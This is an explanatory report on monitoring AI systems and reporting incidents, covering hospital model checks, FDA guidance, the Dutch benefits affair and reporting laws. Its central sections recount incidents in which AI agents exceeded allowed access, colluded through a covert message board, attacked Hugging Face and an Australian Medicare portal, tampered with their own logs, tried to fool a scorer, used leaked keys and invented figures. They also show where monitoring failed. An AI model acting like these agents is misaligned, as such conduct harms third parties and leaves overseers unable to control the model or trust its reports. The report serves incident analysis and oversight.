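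Hospitals may not need an exact estimate of how well a model performs. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) describes a different aim, which is to limit how long patients are exposed to a faulty model. To do this, hospitals can track patients the model doesn't flag. If the model affects care only through alerts, these patients are treated as they would be without it. Suppose 18 of 900 such patients deteriorated last year and 36 did this year. Either the model is missing more cases or the patients have changed, and the hospital has reason to investigate. But the comparison would be misleading if nurses were so busy with alerts that they neglected everyone else.

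### Which hospitals check their models

Paige Nong and colleagues used a 2023 survey to study whether American hospitals test prediction models on their own patients' data. Among hospitals that used such models, 61 per cent had evaluated them for accuracy and 44 per cent for bias, according to the University of Minnesota, where Nong works.

A newer survey, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), reports that by 2024, 82 per cent evaluated accuracy and 74 per cent bias. These figures probably overstate the improvement on Nong's results, because they include hospitals that checked only a few of their models. The share that checked all or most of them rose by less. Nearly all the improvement was at hospitals that belong to a larger group.

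| Hospitals that checked all or most of their models | All | Independent | Part of a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| For accuracy, 2023 | 63% | 44% | 66% |
| For accuracy, 2024 | 71% | 41% | 76% |
| For bias, 2023 | 44% | 30% | 46% |
| For bias, 2024 | 57% | 31% | 62% |
| After installation, 2024 | 58% | 38% | 62% |

Money and expertise explain part of the gap. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that hospitals with higher profit margins tested more often, as did those that built their own models. Nong worries that poorer hospitals buy off-the-shelf models that may not suit their patients.

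Small hospitals also have too few cases to measure a model's performance precisely. If one sees 20 patients with sepsis in a year and its model catches 12, the true detection rate could plausibly be from about 40 to 80 per cent. A hospital group can combine records from many sites, although the average may hide a site where the model does badly.

The survey probably overstates how much hospitals know. Hospitals reported their own practices, about half responded, and a single check after installation could count the same as continuous monitoring. Another 18 per cent of the hospitals that used these models did not know whether anyone evaluated the models after installation.

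### Colonoscopy without AI

Hospitals also need to know how well their doctors would perform if the AI were unavailable. Few measure this, but a trial in Poland made it possible to do so. In late 2021, four centres installed an AI tool that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. The centres then switched the tool on or off according to the date.

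*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before and the three months after an AI tool was introduced. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before the tool was introduced and in 22.4 per cent of 648 afterwards. If loss of skill caused the whole difference, the doctors missed adenomas in about 39 of those 648 patients that they would have found before the tool was introduced.

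The fall in detection remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex. Doctors may have come to rely on the tool, as pilots do with automation, and looked less carefully when it was off. In an earlier experiment they cite, doctors moved their eyes less while using this kind of AI.

But Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme at the same time, on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and did almost twice as many examinations as before. The new patients may have differed in ways that were not recorded, or busier doctors may have spent less time looking. The researchers had no data on how long doctors took to withdraw the camera, which is when they do most of the looking. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that it is unclear whether all the patients in the second group were randomly assigned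 to it.

Another reason for caution is that doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations with AI, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. Trials usually find that such tools raise the rate, by about 8 percentage points in one analysis that Zhou cites. A change in the patients or the pace of work would lower the rate both with and without AI, so it could explain this result at least as well as a loss of skill. There was also no group of doctors who never used the tool to show how much the rate fell for other reasons.

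By contrast, a Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, found no decline in detection without AI. It followed one hospital from 2021 to 2023, with AI in half of its examination rooms, and analysed 4,712 patients. This study lasted much longer and compared rooms over the same period, but it was also observational, and doctors at one specialist centre may not be typical.

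Researchers could settle the question by randomly assigning doctors to work with or without AI for several months, then testing them all without it. A hospital can measure how well its doctors perform without AI by switching the tool off on random days, as the Polish centres did. If it always leaves the tool on, it will have no record of how well they do alone.

### What the FDA plans

The FDA has discussed monitoring AI devices in use but has not yet set detailed rules for it. In draft guidance from January 2025, the agency advised that manufacturers should generally have a plan to detect and respond to changes in performance, according to HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*. That August it issued final guidance on how manufacturers can agree on changes to a device with the agency in advance, which the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of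 AI-Enabled Devices* describes. A manufacturer can then make those changes, such as retraining a model on new data, without another application. This makes drift easier to correct, but a hospital also needs to record when the model changed, or it may wrongly attribute a shift in results to a change in its patients.

In autumn 2025 the FDA asked the public how to detect and manage drift. Covington's *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), a law firm's summary, stresses that the request did not propose any requirements. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* reports that manufacturers replied that existing quality controls, such as complaint handling, should be enough. One of these manufacturers was Olympus, which made the tool in the Polish study. But complaints are a poor way to find drift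 in a prediction model, because a patient the model fails to flag usually doesn't know the model exists.

In 2026 the FDA relaxed its oversight of software whose recommendations doctors can review for themselves, according to *AI as health care*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells. The agency's priorities for the year included new frameworks for evaluating devices in use, but these had not appeared when the firm wrote. MedTech Dive notes that some of the models in hospitals are not regulated as medical devices, so the frameworks may not cover them. Hospitals have to check those models themselves, including the independent hospitals that now do the least checking.

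## The July 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident: who noticed what, and when

Hospitals often can't tell what a model has done because nobody recorded how staff responded to it. OpenAI kept long records of what its AI agents did in July 2026, but it still learned late that they had broken into another company's systems.

The agents were taking a security evaluation called ExploitGym, which tests how well a model can find and use flaws in software. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, without direct internet access. Some agents found they could leave one another notes in a shared store of software packages, which became a message board. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents on the main board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that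 hosts AI models and datasets. Most ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

### What people saw

The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's 26 August technical report. The last column shows the number of days until 20 July, when OpenAI recognised that its agents were probably behind the intrusion. Where an entry covers several days, the count starts on 5 July for the outage and 11 July for the intrusion.

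| Date in 2026 | Signal | What people did | Days until 20 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent posts the first message, asking for a missing file | No response on record | 69 |
| About 26 May | A team sees an agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | No response on record | 55 |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool reports unusual network activity | Responders trace it to an evaluation and the message board, but on-call staff advise that the run need not stop | 23 |
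| 4–5 July | Heavy use by agents crashes the software store | Responders find that agents had gained administrator control, and rebuild the store | 15 |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cuts off their access on 13 July | 9 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion | The next day OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data were affected | 4 |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool reports unusual activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI begins to stop the evaluation | 1 |

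The detection lag depends on which problem we count. OpenAI took nine days to recognise the break-in. It took about two weeks to notice that agents were communicating, if we count the team that saw the message board in late May, and nearly eight more weeks to learn what this had led to. The agents gained control of the software store on 26 June, and an alert came the next day, but responders did not discover the takeover until 5 July.

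Hugging Face acted much faster, ending the agents' access about two days after the first successful intrusion. The attack had already weakened by then because many agents had stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons Wijk and colleagues could not establish.

OpenAI discovered the break-in indirectly, while investigating a 19 July alert from its own monitoring. The alert concerned agents' activity inside OpenAI, which OpenAI describes as separate from the events that led to the attack on Hugging Face. Among files the agents had saved, staff found Hugging Face credentials. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and heard that they had already been revoked. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server.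 If the agents had done nothing more after 13 July, OpenAI might have had to wait for Hugging Face to tell it about the break-in.

Stopping the agents took time as well. The alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and staff began shutting down the evaluation at 17:37. By 23 July, OpenAI believed it had shut down all work involving that family of research models, but on 29 July it found another version and shut that down too.

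### Facts that different teams held

By 5 July, people at OpenAI had seen agents communicating, reaching the internet without permission and taking control of shared software. They had also traced some of this to a particular evaluation. But they learned these facts at different times. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or understand its importance.

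This affected how the company responded to the outage. Responders repaired the software store, blocked the routes the agents had used and reported the flaw to the store's developer. These steps were reasonable for a security flaw, but they did not deal with a group of agents that had spent weeks looking for ways around their restrictions and telling one another what they found. The evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had set up a new message board.

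OpenAI needed somebody to connect the observation in May, the alert in June and the outage in July. A better sensor would have added little. FirstEnergy had a similar problem in 2003, when its computer staff and its operators each knew only part of what had gone wrong.

Poor communication between teams explains only part of what happened. The responders on 27 June connected the unusual traffic, the message board and the evaluation, but the on-call staff still saw no need to stop. One possible reason is that an alarm about hacking is easy to dismiss during a hacking test. The staff might have judged it differently had they known that agents had already reached the internet in May, but OpenAI does not say in its report whether they knew. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company both missed warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI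 accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

The agents could also have raised the alarm. Many wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. Wijk and colleagues searched the records for agents that considered warning a person and found between three and six. None of them warned a person. Some reasoned that reporting was not their job, and others saw no way to reach anyone. A few posted their concerns on the message board instead.

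### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI (2026) announced the incident on 21 July. On 29 July it named two outside organisations that would assess the models' behaviour: METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and they estimate that they used about $400,000 worth of computing credits.

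Their two main sets of records were more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board, and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the pieces of words that language models process. If the transcripts averaged only one million tokens each, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 years of full-time work to read them all.

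The two sets of records overlapped, so the researchers could check how complete they were. A complete collection of transcripts would include the author of every message on the board. At first the researchers had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. They searched these for whoever wrote each of 15 messages about the attack and found only three of the writers. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and estimated that those transcripts held roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity.

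For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule and chose transcripts that mentioned the message board. This time the researchers traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that produced them, and found a likely author for six more. They concluded that they had a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. Few of the investigators described so far measured their own coverage so directly.

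They had thought a recurring word in the messages referred to a stage in one of the agents' projects. From the larger set, they learned that it was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work. They also learned that agents had successfully tampered with some records, something they had missed on earlier visits.

The researchers also had trouble establishing when things happened, because the transcripts recorded roughly when each agent started and stopped but not when it took each action. They estimated the missing times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock, for example in a reply from a website. When they hid known times and tried to predict them, their median error was about 12 seconds, but estimates could be hours off in stretches with few clock readings. Investigators of the 2003 blackout had faced a similar problem with recorders whose clocks disagreed.

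Both reports appeared on 26 August, 37 days after OpenAI recognised the link. In the meantime, AI executives demanded more information (Fortune, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, 2026). OpenAI presented a timeline at a security conference on 5 August, but nearly two weeks later Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the public still did not know what the company had asked the agents to do.

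The two reports largely agree about what happened but differ about why. OpenAI describes agents that wanted to find or steal the answers to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues think that most wanted to learn how the evaluation was scored so they could fool the scorer. In a sample of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour, about 60 per cent were mainly trying to do this, and about 30 per cent were mainly looking for solutions or other agents' records. An AI model classified the agents' motives, and the researchers had no time to check its classifications carefully.

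### AI agents that read other agents' records

The researchers relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which they call "often-unreliable", for almost all of the analysis. Some of these agents managed other agents. The agents searched every transcript for particular kinds of behaviour, chose examples and wrote summaries. The researchers then checked some of the results by hand.

The researchers caught several errors by the analysis agents. One agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted a harmful change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, and the analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.

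The choice of model is also a problem, because GPT-5.6 Sol ran about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues did not catch it lying in its analysis, but they were not confident they would have noticed. An independent model might have made different mistakes, so comparing its results with Sol's could have exposed some errors. But two models can miss the same error, so agreement between them would not have proved the analysis correct.

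Handing over the reading also left more material than three people could manage. The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, and the researchers had little time to read the analysis from several of their 12 searches across the full set of transcripts. They still judge that the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI. Two sets of records and Hugging Face support their general findings, such as the existence of a large coordinated group, but their accounts of what individual agents intended deserve less confidence.

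### Logs within an agent's reach

Wijk and colleagues found that agents had altered small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts, but OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two groups may have examined different records, though neither report resolves the difference.

All the alterations the researchers found were small tests and easy to recognise. This is somewhat reassuring, because they would expect to see intermediate attempts before any agent managed to hide its actions completely. But clumsy alterations are easier to find than careful ones, so the 7 per cent figure may be too low.

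Investigators usually treat a log as a record of what a system did. An autopilot cannot edit the flight recorder, and the faulty AWS software did not try to change its own logs. But a log is weaker evidence when an agent can reach the system that records its actions, and investigators then need another record that the agent cannot change. Comparing the transcripts with the message board helped here because an agent would have had to alter both consistently. Hugging Face's records provided a further check.

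By the time OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had gained enough control that they could probably have edited it. The researchers saw no successful edits up to 13 July but had no transcripts from the following week. A company could avoid much of this doubt by sending each entry to separate storage as soon as it is written.

### What the outside researchers could not check

OpenAI limited the independent investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July and to seven questions about the models, their instructions and their behaviour. The researchers did not assess the company's safeguards, its response or its plans to prevent another incident. They saw only one transcript from before the software store was rebuilt on 6 July.

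They therefore could not verify most of the timeline of what OpenAI's staff noticed. The late-May observation, the advice on 27 June and the alert on 19 July rest on the company's own account. OpenAI had some reason to present its response favourably, although the account includes several facts that embarrass the company.

The researchers also depended on OpenAI for data. They could request records but not retrieve them from its systems, and they could not run the research model that did most of the attacking. OpenAI could remove any non-public information before publication. It allowed 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, so the researchers had to paraphrase others. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where their report notes it.

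METR needs AI companies to keep inviting it in, and its researchers also acknowledge worrying that a harsh report might discourage future invitations. They say this affected some drafting and redaction judgments, but they stand by their conclusions. An investigator with a legal right to the records would have less reason to worry about losing access.

### More monitoring

OpenAI plans to extend automated monitoring of models' written reasoning and actions to all work in which a model uses tools. It previously focused this monitoring on its staff's use of AI for coding. The system is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company is also deciding in advance which kinds of behaviour staff must report to senior people,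 and who may stop an evaluation.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but the company designed and tested the system knowing what to look for, and it does not report a false alarm rate. With tens of thousands of agents running, even a low rate could take up much of the staff's time, as it does with ordinary software alarms.

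The alert on 27 June came two weeks before the break-in and did not prevent it, so an alarm one day ahead would not have helped either if staff had responded in the same way. The new rule on pausing may matter more than the new monitoring, because staff no longer have to prove that an alarm is serious before they act.

What the system counts will also matter. When OpenAI later reviewed one of the research model's training runs, it found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had risen sharply. The overall rate had stayed fairly steady, so someone watching only that rate would have seen little reason for concern.

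Monitoring written reasoning works only if the reasoning reveals what an agent is doing. In this incident it often did, since agents wrote openly about fooling the scorer and only rarely about hiding from people. Monitors would catch less if a later model behaved the same way but wrote less about its plans.

### A lapse, or a limit on human understanding

The incident could be an organisational lapse that better procedures would correct. People at OpenAI saw the message board more than six weeks before the break-in, and one message was enough to show that supposedly isolated agents were communicating. OpenAI had also given agents tasks that may have been impossible. No model had solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and these 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI could remove such tasks, but agents may meet impossible tasks elsewhere.

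If this explanation is right, the time between a serious alert and a pause should fall from weeks to about an hour under OpenAI's new rules, and stay there as the company runs more agents. Investigators of similar incidents should keep finding an early warning that somebody saw and did not pass on. Companies that share warnings well should have fewer break-ins than companies with equally capable models that don't.

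A more worrying explanation is that groups of agents are becoming too large and fast for people to understand. In the three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents posted 1,188 messages, or more than six a minute. Over the next few days they developed personal mailboxes, rules for stopping one another's work, and signatures to prove who wrote a message. Someone who understood the board on the first evening would have had to relearn much of it by the fourth day.

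If this explanation is right, staff will get an alert and pause the agents, but they will have to decide whether to restart them without knowing what the agents had been doing. Each reconstruction should need more computing than the last and leave more of the evidence that no person has read. Better communication between teams would help people detect incidents sooner, but it would not much improve their explanations of what happened.

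Reports about other companies and OpenAI's own organisation do not clearly favour either explanation. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that Anthropic's models also gained unauthorised access to real organisations during evaluations. This makes it less likely that OpenAI's habits alone were to blame, but Anthropic had set up those evaluations incorrectly, which is also an organisational failure. The article also reports that OpenAI dissolved its preparedness team in July, too late to explain why staff did not act on the signals in May and June.

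The late detection looks mainly like an organisational lapse, because people already had the early signals, which were few and easy to read. The investigation better supports the worry about scale, since three experts with $400,000 of computing had to trust summaries they could not fully check. A company could test both explanations with drills. It could plant a harmless unauthorised message between two agents and time how long staff take to pause them. It could also ask staff to explain what a larger group of agents has been doing, before showing them the full record. If staff pause the agents within an hour but their explanations get worse as the group grows, better procedures will have solved only part of the problem.

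## Reporting AI incidents: laws, lags and investigations

Drills might help OpenAI's staff notice problems sooner, but outsiders would still depend on what the company found and chose to disclose. Several governments have therefore begun to require companies to report serious AI incidents. A report helps only if someone recognises the harm and an official with the power to act reads it. In the Netherlands this took years, even though the people harmed complained from the start.

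### The Dutch childcare-benefits affair

From 2013, the Dutch Tax Administration used a self-learning model to choose which childcare benefit applications to check. The model gave each application a risk score, and officials examined those with the highest scores without seeing the reasons for the scores. For some years, one input was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in 2020 that using this input was discriminatory and unlawful.

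A check could ruin a family because the Tax Administration treated the benefit as all or nothing. Parents who could not prove they had paid their full share of the childcare costs had to repay the whole year's benefit, and some owed tens of thousands of euros. Officials identified some of the victims without the model. In 2014, officials who suspected a childcare agency in Eindhoven of fraud stopped payments to about 300 of its customers. An inspector who studied only the model could have found the citizenship input but not the repayment rule or the treatment of the Eindhoven families.

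Parents soon objected and went to court. The courts judged each family's case separately, and the Council of State, the highest administrative court, upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the Tax Administration, wrote in a memo that the agency had acted wrongly in the Eindhoven case and should compensate the parents. Her superiors did not follow her advice, and the memo became public only in October 2020. The National Ombudsman published similar criticism in August 2017. Journalists and members of parliament began to connect the cases in 2018.

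A parliamentary committee put the evidence together in December 2020, more than six years after the Eindhoven families lost their payments. The committee needed only about half a year to establish the main facts. Most of the delay came earlier, while officials and judges treated the complaints as separate disputes over money. The government resigned in January 2021, and the state has since recognised about 40,000 parents as victims.

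In December 2022 the Dutch government opened a public register of algorithms used by its agencies. An entry typically describes an algorithm's purpose, the data it uses, its legal basis and the role of staff. If such a register had existed in 2014 and the Tax Administration had filled in its entry honestly, outsiders could have seen that its algorithm used citizenship. But agencies write their own entries and may leave out details that would help fraudsters. The register also doesn't show how many decisions were wrong or how many people complained. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems in central government and found only 5 per cent of them in the register.

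### Four reporting duties

The newer laws require reports of particular events.

| Rule | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Reports so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days after becoming aware; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or a widespread breach | National market surveillance authority | None expected before December 2027 |
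| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Companies that signed the code and make the most capable models | Similar harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days after becoming aware, depending on the harm; 5 for a cybersecurity breach | EU AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | No published count |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, the largest and most capable | Death or injury from theft or loss of control of a model; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises such a risk | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services | First annual summary due in 2027 |
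| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Similar to California's list | 72 hours after learning of the incident | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Duty starts on 1 January 2027 |

Article 73 depends on the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which the EU postponed in July 2026. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and public benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The Act also requires makers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, and they can follow the voluntary code of practice to show that they comply.

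All four deadlines start when the company learns of the incident, so an incident it misses has no deadline. Under Article 73, the provider must also establish that its system caused the harm or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The Dutch benefits model would count as high-risk under the AI Act, and discrimination could count as a serious incident. But the Tax Administration ran the model itself, so it would have had to report its own discrimination to another authority. Its managers did not accept that they were at fault even when their own legal adviser told them so.

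The code of practice does the most to address this problem. Signatories should look for incidents in news coverage, social media and incident databases, and make it easy for users and other companies to report them. These measures don't help if an AI agent enters a server and nobody notices. California accepts reports from members of the public, which helps only when an outsider has seen something. New York's shorter deadline gets known incidents to officials sooner but doesn't affect how long companies take to find them.

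These rules may even give companies a reason not to look for incidents, because a developer that searches every record of its agents' activity will find more incidents that it has to report than one that searches a small sample. Companies do have to plan how to detect incidents, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, has a section on detecting and assessing critical safety incidents. But the laws let each company decide how thoroughly to search.

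All four duties also direct the report to a public authority. They do not require the company to tell the organisation whose systems its model entered, although data-protection law may require this if personal information leaks.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI asked an internal model without the usual safeguards of its public products to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes what followed, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November. The model first tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then turned to the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page. It read program files and settings and created a small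 test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records.

Services Australia, which runs the portal, has a round-the-clock security centre but learned of the intrusion from OpenAI. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's security team reviewed billions of runs, and it had recorded the portal intrusion by 12 August. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September. OpenAI therefore took up to 55 days from 18 June to discover the access and at least another 29 to report it. The total is 84 days, as in the Tom's Hardware headline *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, or 83 by Australian dates, because it was early on 19 June there when the agent entered the portal.

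A reporting deadline could have shortened only the second part of the delay. A 15-day limit would have expired on 27 August, two weeks before the email, and a 72-hour limit on 15 August. Even then, Services Australia would have waited about eight weeks. The American laws would probably not have required a report, since nobody was hurt and the access did not obviously create a catastrophic risk.

OpenAI said it had spent the time between discovery and notice "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. That was a poor reason to delay telling the owner of a vulnerable server. OpenAI could have described the flaw before it understood why its model had misbehaved, and Services Australia could then have protected the portal. OpenAI has since said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's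 agent got into a Medicare portal in June*, 2026). At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and said it was "better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*).

The warning also moved slowly inside the Australian government. OpenAI had emailed it to a public inbox that staff checked once a day, so nobody read it until the afternoon of 11 September. Staff confirmed the flaw on 15 September, informed the Australian Signals Directorate (the country's digital intelligence agency) and took the portal offline that evening. The portal had stayed online for 88 days after the agent broke in, including five days after OpenAI's email. The offices of the prime minister and his deputy were told on 19 September. Australia's AI Safety Institute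 was also told that day, the same day a member of the responsible minister's staff asked whether anyone had informed the institute.

Services Australia rated the incident "low impact", while the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, later called it "utterly unacceptable". The agency judged the incident by the data lost, which was minor. Marles was responding to a foreign company's AI agent entering a government system without permission. A law that requires reports only of serious incidents has to specify whether seriousness depends on the data lost or on the unauthorised access. Otherwise, companies will reasonably judge incidents by the data lost.

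Like OpenAI, the agency had reasons to keep the matter quiet. On 18 September its head of cybersecurity planned to ask the company to publish nothing without mutual agreement. Public disclosure can expose a weakness before staff have repaired it, so it makes sense to warn the affected organisation immediately and the public later.

### Discovery lag and disclosure lag

OpenAI published its own voluntary standard on 16 September, six days after it emailed Services Australia. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came with six reports of other incidents, and Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*, a Romanian news article, gives dates for two of them. Together with the Medicare case, they show how differently the delays can divide:

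| Incident | Happened | Found | Disclosed | Days to discovery | Days from discovery to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent enters the Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September, to the agency | Up to 55 | At least 29 |
| Model adds unrelated instructions to its own work summaries | 18 July | 9 August | 16 September, to the public | 22 | 38 |
| Model uses access keys it found in public code | 15 May | 25 May | 16 September, to the public | 10 | 114 |

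In the third case, a model looking for revenue data tried access keys that other people had accidentally left in public code. One key worked but did not give it the data, so the model invented the figures and attributed them to the website it was supposed to consult. OpenAI found this within ten days and took nearly four months to tell the public. Better monitoring could have shortened the delay by at most ten days here, compared with up to 55 days in the Medicare case.

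OpenAI said the six reports covered behaviour it had observed in the previous six months. Yet The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* dates one incident to October 2025, 11 months before publication. Both statements could be true if OpenAI found the incident months after it happened, so a report should say both when an incident happened and when it was found.

Under the new framework, employees flag possible incidents, safety staff investigate them, and the company decides which cases to publish. According to Tom's Hardware, incidents that affect a third party go on a "Slow Track", though the company intends to publish an initial notice as soon as possible. Varghese, in *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior*, says the Hugging Face attack would have gone on the track for large investigations. A full account of a complicated incident can reasonably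 take longer, but affected third parties most need an early warning.

By the October hearing, OpenAI had told the New South Wales government about another intrusion within 48 hours, according to The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks*. The company credited new measures, including real-time alarms for unauthorised internet activity during tests. The state would also need to know how long the intrusion had gone unnoticed before those 48 hours began to judge how much had improved.

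Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had reached the live systems of three organisations in six test runs, TechFeed reports. It found the six by reviewing 141,006 cybersecurity test runs. An outside company operated the test environment, and a configuration error had left it connected to the internet, although the models' instructions described it as an offline simulation. One model, Claude Opus 4.7, continued after recognising that it had probably reached a real system. Anadolu Agency reported that the affected tests went back to April, so Anthropic disclosed the earliest nearly four months after it happened. Press accounts do not show how much of that time passed before Anthropic found the problem.

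Google's incidents are harder to date. Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, the non-profit that took part in the Hugging Face investigation, access to internal models and non-public information for a joint report in May. The report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. A shared report lets companies disclose more than they might publish individually, but we can't tell from the total whether Google found its incidents in a day or in three months.

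Outsiders sometimes find evidence of incidents before companies disclose them. In early September, Reuters described thousands of AI agents, believed to be OpenAI's, that had used an abandoned German wiki to trade answers to a timed test. Volunteer researchers then kept finding more sites that agents had used, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). They could do this because the agents had left messages in public, whereas the agent that read files inside the Medicare portal left no such trace.

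### What incident counts measure

Public databases collect cases that companies might never report, but only if someone has noticed them and written about them. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses news coverage. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor's data supplier processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. This method can find a prominent failure within hours but will miss one that no journalist has covered.

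The AI Incident Database also collects public reports, and researchers increasingly use language models to sort them. AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI incident classification* describes a tool that uses Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to summarise each incident and classify its harms and causes, then uses it again to rate the incident's severity. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study that compared eight language models with two expert reviewers. Such a test can show whether models classify reports as people do, but it can't correct a report that leaves out the cause, since the experts would be reading the same report.

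The Loss of Control Observatory looks for AI incidents that may never reach the news. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, runs it with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute. Its researchers search posts on X for clear evidence that an AI system schemed against its user or did something related, such as lying or bypassing a requirement for human approval. They recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, nearly twice as many as in June, and more than 1,600 in the year to that point, according to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026).

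Most of the posts come from software developers who use AI at work. A hospital patient or benefits claimant is much less likely to know that an AI system was involved, so the observatory reasonably believes it undercounts the total. But its count can still rise when the number of incidents does not. Suppose 15,000 developers a month catch an agent disobeying them and 1 per cent post about it, making 150 posts. If 2 per cent post the next month because of news about a hacking attack, there will be 300 posts, even though agents disobeyed no more often. Hugging Face and OpenAI both announced the attack in July, when the observatory's count nearly doubled.

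More people may also have used agents that month, which would increase the harm without making any one agent more dangerous. Researchers cannot separate these explanations using the count alone, but they could by checking a random sample of agents' sessions every month, whether or not anyone had complained. OpenAI's September reports contain figures closer to such a check. Monitors found instructions to hide mistakes or other misbehaviour in 2.15 per cent of the summaries they checked during the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 0.27 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. These percentages do not depend on how many people were paying attention, though they do depend on how well the monitors work.

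News coverage of one database's figures can also raise another database's count. *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (OECD, 2026) is an entry in the OECD's monitor based on a news story about the observatory's July figures. The monitor therefore lists a report about 300 incidents as a separate incident. Adding the two totals would count some harms twice.

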